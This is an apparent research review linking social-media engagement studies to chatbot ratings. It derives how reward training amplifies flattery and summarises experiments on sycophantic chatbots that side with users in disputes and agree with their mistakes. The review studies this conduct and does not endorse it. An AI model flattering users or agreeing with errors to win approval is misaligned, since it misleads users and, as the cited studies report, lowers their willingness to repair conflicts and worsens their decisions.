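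Readers also differ in how strongly they are drawn to negative stories. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found that these differences persisted. *The Paradox of Negative News* argues that people at first pay more attention to negative news but start to avoid it as exposure builds up. A headline test records a single choice, so it would detect the initial attention but not the later avoidance.

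### Sharing without judging accuracy

Survey experiments can show how much readers care about truth, which the Upworthy tests cannot, because Upworthy's headlines all described real stories. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed people true and false headlines and asked some of them whether each one was accurate and others whether they would share it. Whether a headline was true had a large effect on judgements of accuracy but little effect on willingness to share. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* reports the same gap for claims about the pandemic, with people willing to share false headlines that they could apparently have recognised as false.

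Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, point out that an overwhelming majority of participants in this research say it is important to share only accurate news. They attribute the sharing of false news to inattention, meaning that people often don't think about accuracy when deciding what to share. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* contrasts this with the possibility that people share falsehoods knowingly, for instance to provoke others. A reminder about accuracy should change what inattentive people share, but not what people share when they already know it is false.

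The usual reminder is a single question, asked before the main task, about whether an unrelated headline is accurate. In the COVID-19 study, participants then saw 15 true and 15 false headlines and rated on a six-point scale how likely they would be to share each. The reminder nearly tripled discernment, measured as how much more willing participants were to share true headlines than false ones.

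Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated that experiment with newer headlines and a registered plan. The first 701 participants showed no effect (p = 0.67), although the sample was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters the size of the original. The plan then called for more data. In the pooled sample of 1,583, discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, and the effect was about half the original size. The p-value of 0.017 overstates the evidence because it isn't adjusted for the earlier test. The prompt reduced the sharing of false headlines, whereas in the original study it had mainly increased the sharing of true ones.

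The largest estimate comes from the group that developed the method. Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 experiments the group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants, and analysed them all in the same way. They included unpublished experiments, so the estimate isn't skewed by leaving out failed studies. Without the prompts, average willingness to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The prompts lowered it by about 10% for false headlines, to 0.31, and made no significant difference for true ones.

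Discernment rose by 72%, from about 0.05 to about 0.09, so even right after a reminder people were only slightly more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The effect was smaller in samples that resembled the general population than among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Most of this evidence concerns what people say they would share, but Pennycook and Rand cite a large field experiment in which messages about accuracy also improved what was shared by Twitter users who had been posting low-quality news.

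The framing of the questions may account for part of the original gap between judging and sharing. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* found that framing changed how well people separated accurate from inaccurate statements when they were asked about sharing, but not when they were asked about accuracy. This counts against inattention as the whole explanation and suggests that answers about sharing are easy to shift, as the prompt experiments found. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers judged each claim before deciding whether to share it, and they were more willing to share the false claims they had misjudged as true. Judging the claims first may have made accuracy more prominent.

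A more pointed warning can reduce sharing of true items as well as false ones. In *Good news or bad news?*, researchers told high-school students that positive content is more likely to be misinformation. The students became much less willing to share false items and slightly less willing to share true ones.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Headline tests and surveys leave out the software that decides what people see. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as a retweet, a reply or a stay of at least two minutes. Ranking this way treats behaviour as a revealed preference, on the assumption that users want what they engage with. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked.

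Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the ideological leaning, any hostility to their political opponents, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

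Because each person rated both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results. The table gives some of the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological tweets.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

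Among political tweets, the ranked ones were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD each). They made readers feel worse about their opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Across all tweets, the ranked ones made readers feel more sadness (0.09 SD), anxiety (0.12 SD) and happiness (0.12 SD), so the ranking did not select only for anger. GPT-4 rated the tweets themselves similarly, so the results don't depend on readers misjudging what authors felt.

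Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. But users said they preferred the ranked tweets only slightly, and for politics they preferred the unranked ones. Since they still preferred the ranked tweets overall, the ranking probably chose non-political tweets that they liked better.

The audit captured one moment per visit, so it cannot show lasting effects on users' opinions. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking made no significant difference to hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. The participants in the audit were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. However, comparing the ranking with the chronological feed may understate its effects. People tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown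 them and may learn to write what it promotes, so the unranked tweets already reflected some of its influence.

#### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the ratings to build a third feed for each person. They gave each of the roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

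The new feed was more civil almost entirely because it removed things the reader disagreed with. It had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The study did not detect any improvement over Twitter's ranking in how readers felt about either side. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

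Two details of the simulation limit this conclusion. The pool was tiny, and about half of it had been selected using engagement metrics, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Many tweets also had the same score, and the researchers broke ties at random. When they instead broke ties by ranking hostile tweets lower, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents and no more tweets from the reader's own side.

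Asking people about one post at a time may also miss what they want from a feed as a whole. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between posts that tend to draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. They also considered the diversity and balance of the whole feed. Someone might reject each opposing tweet but still want some in their feed.

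### Replies and personal values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) examined the feed of X, formerly Twitter, in more detail. It covered 715 American users in September and October 2024, and the sample matched national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism, and a browser extension collected both their ranked feed and the posts from accounts they followed. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, the researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values and compared them with each person's answers.

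Posts from followed accounts reflected users' values, but the more a post conflicted with a user's stated values, the more likely the algorithm was to amplify it. The researchers trace this mainly to replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), participants mostly liked and reposted, and replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. But people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the ranking seemed to learn more from replies than from likes and reposts. An angry reply to a politician would then bring more posts of the same sort, which gave the user more chances to reply.

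A rare action can have this much influence if the ranking gives it a high weight. Replies are only 6.8% of what users do, but if a ranking counted each reply as much as 14 other interactions, replies would account for about half of the total weight. That weight is hypothetical, but the same problem arises in any system that adds up different signals and gives a high value to an uncommon one.

The study was observational, so it cannot show that the replies caused the mismatch. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein told 404 Media that this could be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are more willing to argue with it. In an article for Stuff, the researchers write that the feed was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe, which is consistent with the first explanation.

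Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the feed's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. He said that X had since given this prediction 15 times as much weight for posts by friends, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If so, much of the problem came from giving likely replies to strangers the same weight as likely replies to friends. Bier gave no data that outsiders could use to check the claim.

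### How far clicks, shares and stated wishes diverge

The Upworthy tests measured particular emotions as well as general negativity, so clicking can be roughly compared with sharing. The table shows their results beside those of the New York Times study of e-mailed articles. Each figure is the change in the odds of a click (Upworthy) or in the probability of making the most e-mailed list (New York Times) associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature.

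| Feature | E-mailing New York Times articles | Clicking on Upworthy headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +34% | No clear effect |
| Anxiety or fear | +21% | −0.7% |
| Sadness | −16% | +0.7% |
| Positive wording | +13% | −0.8% |

Three of the four relationships have the opposite sign, and the results for moral language also differ. On Twitter, moral-emotional words usually go with more retweets, but on Upworthy a one-standard-deviation increase in moral words lowered the odds of a click by about 2.4%. Negative words also raised the odds of a click by less when a headline contained moral words.

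Robertson and colleagues attribute the contrast to privacy. Concern about how others see them may make anger and fear matter more when people share an article than when they click on one privately. Robertson told Dolan (2024), in *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*, that only a small subset of users post about politics often, and they tend to hold the most extreme views. Share counts may therefore overrepresent those users, while clicks also include the many people who read and never post.

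The comparison is suggestive at best. Human raters judged the emotion in whole newspaper articles, while software counted words in Upworthy's headlines, which partly explains why the click effects are so much smaller. The audiences and years also differ. The result for anger was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that anger has no effect, and in exploratory analyses, combinations of emotions such as outrage were associated with more clicks. An experiment that let the same people click on and share the same items would be a better test of the privacy explanation.

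How far people's stated wishes diverge from engagement depends on how researchers ask. When Twitter users judged individual tweets, they slightly preferred the ranked ones overall, and their wishes conflicted with the ranking only on politics. When researchers compared posts on X with people's general values, the relationship was negative. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users choose which of the 19 values their feed should promote, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with that of the engagement feed. These findings need not contradict each other. A person who values tolerance may still want to see a particular intolerant post because it is news or a friend wrote it, and may reply to it angrily without wanting ten more.

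## What the sharing research predicts about chatbot ratings

The sharing studies describe how people react to existing texts, while a chatbot's developer uses people's reactions to change what the model writes. Predicting the result requires a rule for how reactions change the model during training, and some idea of how rating an answer differs from sharing a post.

### How a reward changes the frequency of a feature

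The exact solution for training with a KL penalty, written $\pi^*$ here, follows from rearranging the quantity that training maximises. For a single prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, which makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

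Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as flattery, and 0 if not. The feature's share under $\pi^*$ is the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original share leaves a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{\text{Cov}(g,\, e^{r/\beta})}{Z} \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(g,\, r)}{\beta}$$

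The approximation uses $e^x \approx 1 + x$ and holds when training is weak, meaning $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove both results and apply them to agreement with users' mistakes. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here. If a share $p$ of answers has the feature, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it.

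Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and users approve of 90% of flattering answers and 80% of plain ones. If the reward is the probability of approval, flattering answers get 0.1 more reward, so training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.1/\beta}$.

| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering share | Share according to the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
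| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40.5% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 97% | 100% |

Users in this example like plain answers nearly as much as flattering ones, yet strong training almost eliminates plain answers. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. If the developer used the logarithm of the odds of approval instead of the probability, the 90% and 80% approval rates would become rewards of 2.2 and 1.4, and the flattering share would reach 36% at $\beta = 1$.

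The factor $p(1-p)$ means that training has little effect on how often a feature appears when that feature is very rare. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is confident of the facts and almost never agrees with a mistaken user, training has little agreement to amplify.

Weak training responds to the average reward for each kind of answer, while strong training mostly favors the individual answers with the highest rewards. Suppose plain answers still get a reward of 0.8, but nine in ten flattering answers get only 0.7 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, gets 1.0. Flattery now averages 0.73, and weak training ($\beta = 1$) lowers its share slightly, to 19%. Strong training ($\beta = 0.02$) raises it to 99.8%, nearly all of it the charming kind. A developer who tried weak training first would see flattery decline and could wrongly conclude that the reward discourages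 it.

Best-of-N sampling selects an answer by how its score ranks among the model's own answers, so a tiny difference in score counts as much as a large one if it is consistent.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief about the answer, or had the user challenge the model's first reply. For each question they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers made agreement more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the rest. These were general-purpose reward models, so the proportion could differ for one trained on a company's own user ratings.

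### Features that rise without causing approval

The sharing research found a correlation between moral words and retweets but didn't establish whether the words caused the retweets. Training on user approval will favor a feature that merely correlates with approval, as long as the correlation holds among the model's own answers to the same prompt. For example, if users prefer enthusiastic answers and those answers happen to contain more exclamation marks, the model will learn to use more exclamation marks even if no user cares about them.

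Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested this with a small language model and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Some models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion as well as the right ones. This happened in one of three runs when 50% of the suggestions in training were right, in two of three at both 75% and 90%, and in none at 10% or 25%.

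The change at each training step follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a feature of the text itself, the change in its average level equals its covariance with the factor by which the step multiplied each answer's probability. The sum of these covariances matched the measured change in the model's deference to within 0.016, on a scale where following every wrong suggestion would score about 1. But calculating the factor requires the model from after the step, so the method can explain a change only after it has happened.

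Accuracy can fall in the same way even if no user dislikes accurate answers. Suppose plain answers are right 90% of the time and flattering ones 70%, and users cannot detect this difference in accuracy. If the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 65%, as in the example at $\beta = 0.05$, overall accuracy falls from 86% to 77%.

Repeated rounds of training make these effects larger. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that learns only from outputs that users pick from a set. If the set is very large, $t$ rounds have the same effect as one run with $\beta = 1/t$, so ten rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.1$. The reward grows fastest while the outputs still differ in how much people like them. As training continues, those differences disappear and the model loses variety. Smaller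 sets weaken the effect of each round, and mixing in real data limits the drift.

Users' tastes can also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled people whose tastes shift with exposure to a model's outputs. When training used only outputs that users had picked, an output with an early advantage eventually dominated. When enough reference data was added, the result no longer depended on which output started ahead.

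### How rating differs from sharing

Berger lists several motives for sharing besides looking good, including venting, taking revenge, bonding and persuading others. Most of them need an audience, and nobody else sees a thumbs-up. People think more about how they look when they address a large group, and more about what the listener would find useful when they address one person. Someone who rates an answer can still vent at the company, but cannot impress friends or rally a political side. Berger notes that people also share to see themselves in a particular light, which they can do in private. For a similar reason, users may approve of answers that make them feel perceptive.

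Unlike most news stories, a chatbot's answer is often about the rater's own essay, plan or quarrel, and the rater has usually written the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that when people rate answers to their own prompts, the resulting rewards are more sycophantic than those based on independent people's ratings. Users may welcome support, but they may also believe a mistake in their own prompt and so take agreement for accuracy. Paid annotators who rate answers to other people's prompts share the mistake less often. Their paper does not test this conjecture, but it applies directly to live feedback.

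A chatbot can also adapt to each reader, whereas Upworthy's editors had to choose one headline for everyone. Shapira and colleagues observe that a preference for agreement can operate on both sides of a dispute at once. A model could tell both supporters and opponents of gun control that they are right and show no political lean on average.

Thumbs-up rates also measure something different from share counts. Rathje and Van Bavel describe research in which hostile tweets received more likes in total but fewer likes per retweet. Tweets with fewer likes per retweet also drew more disapproval from human judges, so this ratio was a better guide than total likes to whether the audience liked a tweet. A chatbot's thumbs-up rate is more like that ratio than a raw count, because no ranking system shows one user's answer to thousands of others. Rathje and Van Bavel also cite a survey of 511 Americans,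 who knew that divisive posts spread widely but wanted positive, accurate and nuanced posts to spread instead.

This is a reason for optimism about ratings, but they may come from an unrepresentative minority. According to one estimate in the same review, about 0.1% of Twitter users share 80% of the misinformation there. Chatbot users rate few answers, so a small group with unusual tastes could also largely determine the reward, even though they rate in private.

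### Why longer use can mean less benefit

Even if every user supplied engagement signals, those signals would not reliably show what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps eating them. The guest may love crisps, or may wish the host would take them away.

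In their model, a person has an impulsive side, system 1, and a considered side, system 2, whose preferences count as what the person really wants. The person looks at one item after another. Each item has an average value $v$ to system 2 until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability $q$. Time spent elsewhere is worth $W$ per item. But with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, an item appeals to system 1 and the person moves on to the next one automatically, whether or not system 2 wants to. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

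$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when only system 1 keeps the session going. If $S$ would be negative, system 2 stays away altogether and both quantities are zero. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, two very different changes to the content have the same effect on session length:

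| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More lasting interest | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured only session length would rate the last two versions equally. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company changes only moreishness, the level with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit. Beyond that level, the user quits abruptly. Moreish content can also be more valuable, in which case increasing moreishness helps the user up to a point and then does harm.

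*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends this kind of model to a psychologist chatbot, where system 2 decides whether to start a conversation and system 1 determines how long it lasts. Return visits should then be better evidence of benefit than conversation length, but still limited evidence, because people in the original model return as long as a visit does not leave them worse off. The model does not include thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Rating a response takes a little thought, which may involve system 2, but users do it before they have acted on the advice.

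### Four predictions

Highly rated answers should express arousal more through warmth and enthusiasm than through anger. Anger may help a post spread because sharing it lets people vent or persuade others, but it does little for someone asking for advice in private. Enthusiasm is also high in arousal, but it is pleasant. An experiment could present the same advice in angry, neutral, gently kind and enthusiastic versions. If the angry version earned as many thumbs-ups as the enthusiastic one, the prediction would be wrong. If the gently kind version did as well as the enthusiastic one, users would be rewarding pleasantness, and arousal would add nothing. Rathje and Van Bavel know of no study in which calm, positive content was the most likely to spread, so that result would be a clear difference between rating and sharing.

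Moral language should raise a chatbot's ratings when it sides with the user and lower them when it lectures the user. Brady and colleagues linked moral-emotional words to more sharing, and on some topics the link was stronger among people on the author's own side. In a private chat, only the user's side matters. To test the prediction, researchers could take a user's account of a quarrel with a flatmate and write two answers with equally strong moral words, one blaming the flatmate and one blaming the user. Similar ratings for both would refute the prediction. Counting moral words would be a poor test because gains from siding with users and losses from lecturing them could cancel out.

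Novelty should increase engagement more than approval. Berger's explanation for why people share surprising things is that doing so makes them look interesting, which does not apply to a private rating. People also click on a headline out of curiosity before reading the article, whereas they give a thumbs-up after reading the answer. Familiarity may even help with ratings, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research which found that human preference data favours familiar text, a tendency it named typicality bias. But a surprising claim gives the user something to ask about, which should keep the conversation going. A trial could vary how unexpected an answer is while keeping its accuracy and usefulness the same, then compare the effects on thumbs and on continued conversation in standard deviations. An equal or larger effect on thumbs would count against the prediction. The trial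 would also need to last long enough for a new style to become familiar, because the appeal of Upworthy's headlines seems to have faded.

Accuracy should increase only where users can check it. A programmer finds out quickly whether code runs, but a patient may never learn whether a drug would have prevented a heart attack. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot trained mostly on the preferences of people from a community that favours lifestyle changes. It would tend to recommend diet and exercise over statins, which lower cholesterol, even though those preferences don't change how likely each treatment is to work. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives a matching mathematical condition: retraining on a distorted signal is sure to increase what users truly value if the signal covaries positively with it, but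 may reduce it if the covariance is negative.

Training on ratings could make a model more accurate even if few users check its answers. Suppose half of the answers are right, and 5% of users check them and approve only of right ones, while everyone else approves equally of both. The approval rate is then 0.05 higher for right answers, and at $\beta = 0.05$ training would raise their share to 73% if nothing else affected approval. Being able to check may not be enough, though, since people in the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues were willing to share headlines they could have recognised as false. Experts could test the prediction by grading answers to questions that users can and cannot easily check. The prediction would be wrong if ratings followed accuracy equally well in both groups. This could happen if accurate answers were also clearer or more specific, because users would then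 reward accuracy without recognising it.

### The case against applying sharing research to ratings

The sharing findings may not transfer to ratings. They do not always transfer between forms of sharing, and rating a private answer differs more from retweeting than those forms differ from one another. *From Storytelling to Facebook* compared experiments in which people retold stories with others in which they chose whether to share them online. Negative content had an advantage in both. Information about threats had an advantage in retelling but not in online sharing. Disgusting content had no advantage in either, and people who shared anonymously preferred the neutral versions. Country and circumstances also matter. Rathje and Van Bavel cite research in which affection for one's own party spread better than hostility to the other side on Spanish Twitter, and in which exciting positive content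 was more contagious in Japan.

A sceptic could also object that the predictions draw too little on the sharing research to test it. That research mostly found an advantage for anger, but the first prediction replaces anger with warmth. A simpler theory, that people approve of answers that are pleasant, agree with them and seem to work, would also predict that users favour warmth, resent lectures and don't mind errors they cannot see. Confirming those predictions would therefore be weak evidence that findings on sharing apply to chatbots.

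Rathje and Van Bavel argue that information spreads for similar reasons across settings, since negative and arousing information attracts attention and spreads in offline gossip as well as on social media. They also argue that people often don't like what spreads. These claims make it more plausible that the sharing research applies to engagement signals than to thumbs ratings. They also predict, as the simpler theory does not, that answers that leave users worried or indignant should lengthen conversations while getting fewer thumbs-ups. If such answers also shortened conversations, the simpler theory would explain chatbot feedback better than the sharing research does.

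## Experiments on which chatbot answers people rate highly

Researchers can test some of these predictions by giving people different answers to the same request and asking which they like. Everyone in such an experiment gives a rating, so the results don't depend on the few users who press a feedback button. Most of this work concerns agreement and flattery rather than anger or novelty.

### Agreement in older preference data

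An early analysis used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with

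$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, although it did not rank first in every version of the analysis. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but that is enough to matter in training. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24 under the usual pairwise loss. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution would then raise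 the share of answers with that feature from 20% to about 74%.

Agreement is often the right response, however, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one.

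These crowdworkers therefore rewarded agreement mainly when it was warranted, which weakens the idea that human raters simply like flattery. Models may still learn flattery from their ratings, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

### Advice about personal conflicts

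The strongest experimental evidence that people reward flattery comes from studies of personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. Two used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four posts in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had defended them. Participants imagined that they had written the post and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to endorse the user's actions or to disapprove of them.

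The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the flattering version. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7, and all other scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
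| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, flattery raised the quality rating by about 9% and reduced willingness to repair the conflict by about 10%. Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, and found an apology or an admission of fault in 75% of those written after the critical version, compared with 50% after the flattering one. A thumbs-up on such advice would reflect the higher quality rating but not whether the user apologised.

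People did not seem to notice the flattery. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest, and they used such words about as often for the critical model.

The two experiments with imagined conflicts come close to the proposed test of whether moral language raises a chatbot's ratings only when it sides with the user. Both replies morally judged the same quarrel in a similar style, and people preferred the one that favoured them. This supports the prediction but doesn't fully test it, because the researchers did not match the strength of the moral words.

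The experiments gave less support to the prediction about warmth. In the first, half the participants read a reply in the voice of a close friend and half in a neutral, machine-like voice. After Cheng and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes, tone alone had no significant effect on quality ratings, trust or willingness to return. In the second, telling participants that a human had written the same text raised its quality rating by 0.64 points, as much as siding with participants had raised it in the first experiment. A friendly voice may matter more in a long conversation about one's own life than in a single reply to somebody else's problem.

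The live experiment's main weakness is that it compared flattery only with harsh criticism. According to the preprint, the critical model was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were probably in the right, and a low rating from them was fair. The experiment had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as mild support. The experiments therefore show that people prefer being backed to being condemned, but not whether they prefer flattery to balanced advice.

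### How much agreement people want

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral AI that laid out several perspectives without supporting or opposing the user's side. Every version had the same instructions on tone and formatting. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly about a personal matter with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabeled and in random order, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

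People who picked it more often said they felt understood and found the conversation easy. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said they did so because its advice was objective. A separate experiment with 391 people found a similar pattern. Participants rated the flattering AI 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for making them feel validated and 0.54 higher for emotional support, but there was no clear difference in how informative they found the two (0.07).

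The flattering AI's appeal lasted throughout a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with one of the three AIs every other day or, in a control group, used none. Its users kept rating it as more helpful and more understanding than users of the other two rated theirs, and they felt increasingly understood. Clickbait headlines, by contrast, seem to have lost their appeal as readers got used to them. By the end of the experiment, users of the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

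In other experiments from 2026, participants showed no preference for more flattery. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum of money, how much to give to a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For most decisions, they then talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that either behaved like an ordinary commercial product or had extra instructions to make them feel confident in their leaning.

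Even the ordinary version was flattering, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person already meant to do. The extra instructions raised this to 77%. People rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later conversation, although this difference was not significant at the 5% level. The researchers carried out this choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so it could affect which chatbot they got. These effects on ratings and choices are small, but they are evidence against the idea that users always reward more flattery.

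The choice of model affected ratings more than twice as much as flattery did, with people rating GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o. Flattery barely lowered the chatbot's ratings, but it changed people's decisions much more. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and the extra flattery removed nearly all of this effect.

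Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar ceiling on ratings, and also found that candour clearly lowered them. In their experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits and to disagree when appropriate, while staying respectful. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.78 points lower than the unmodified model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither of two deliberately flattering versions did significantly better than the unmodified model.

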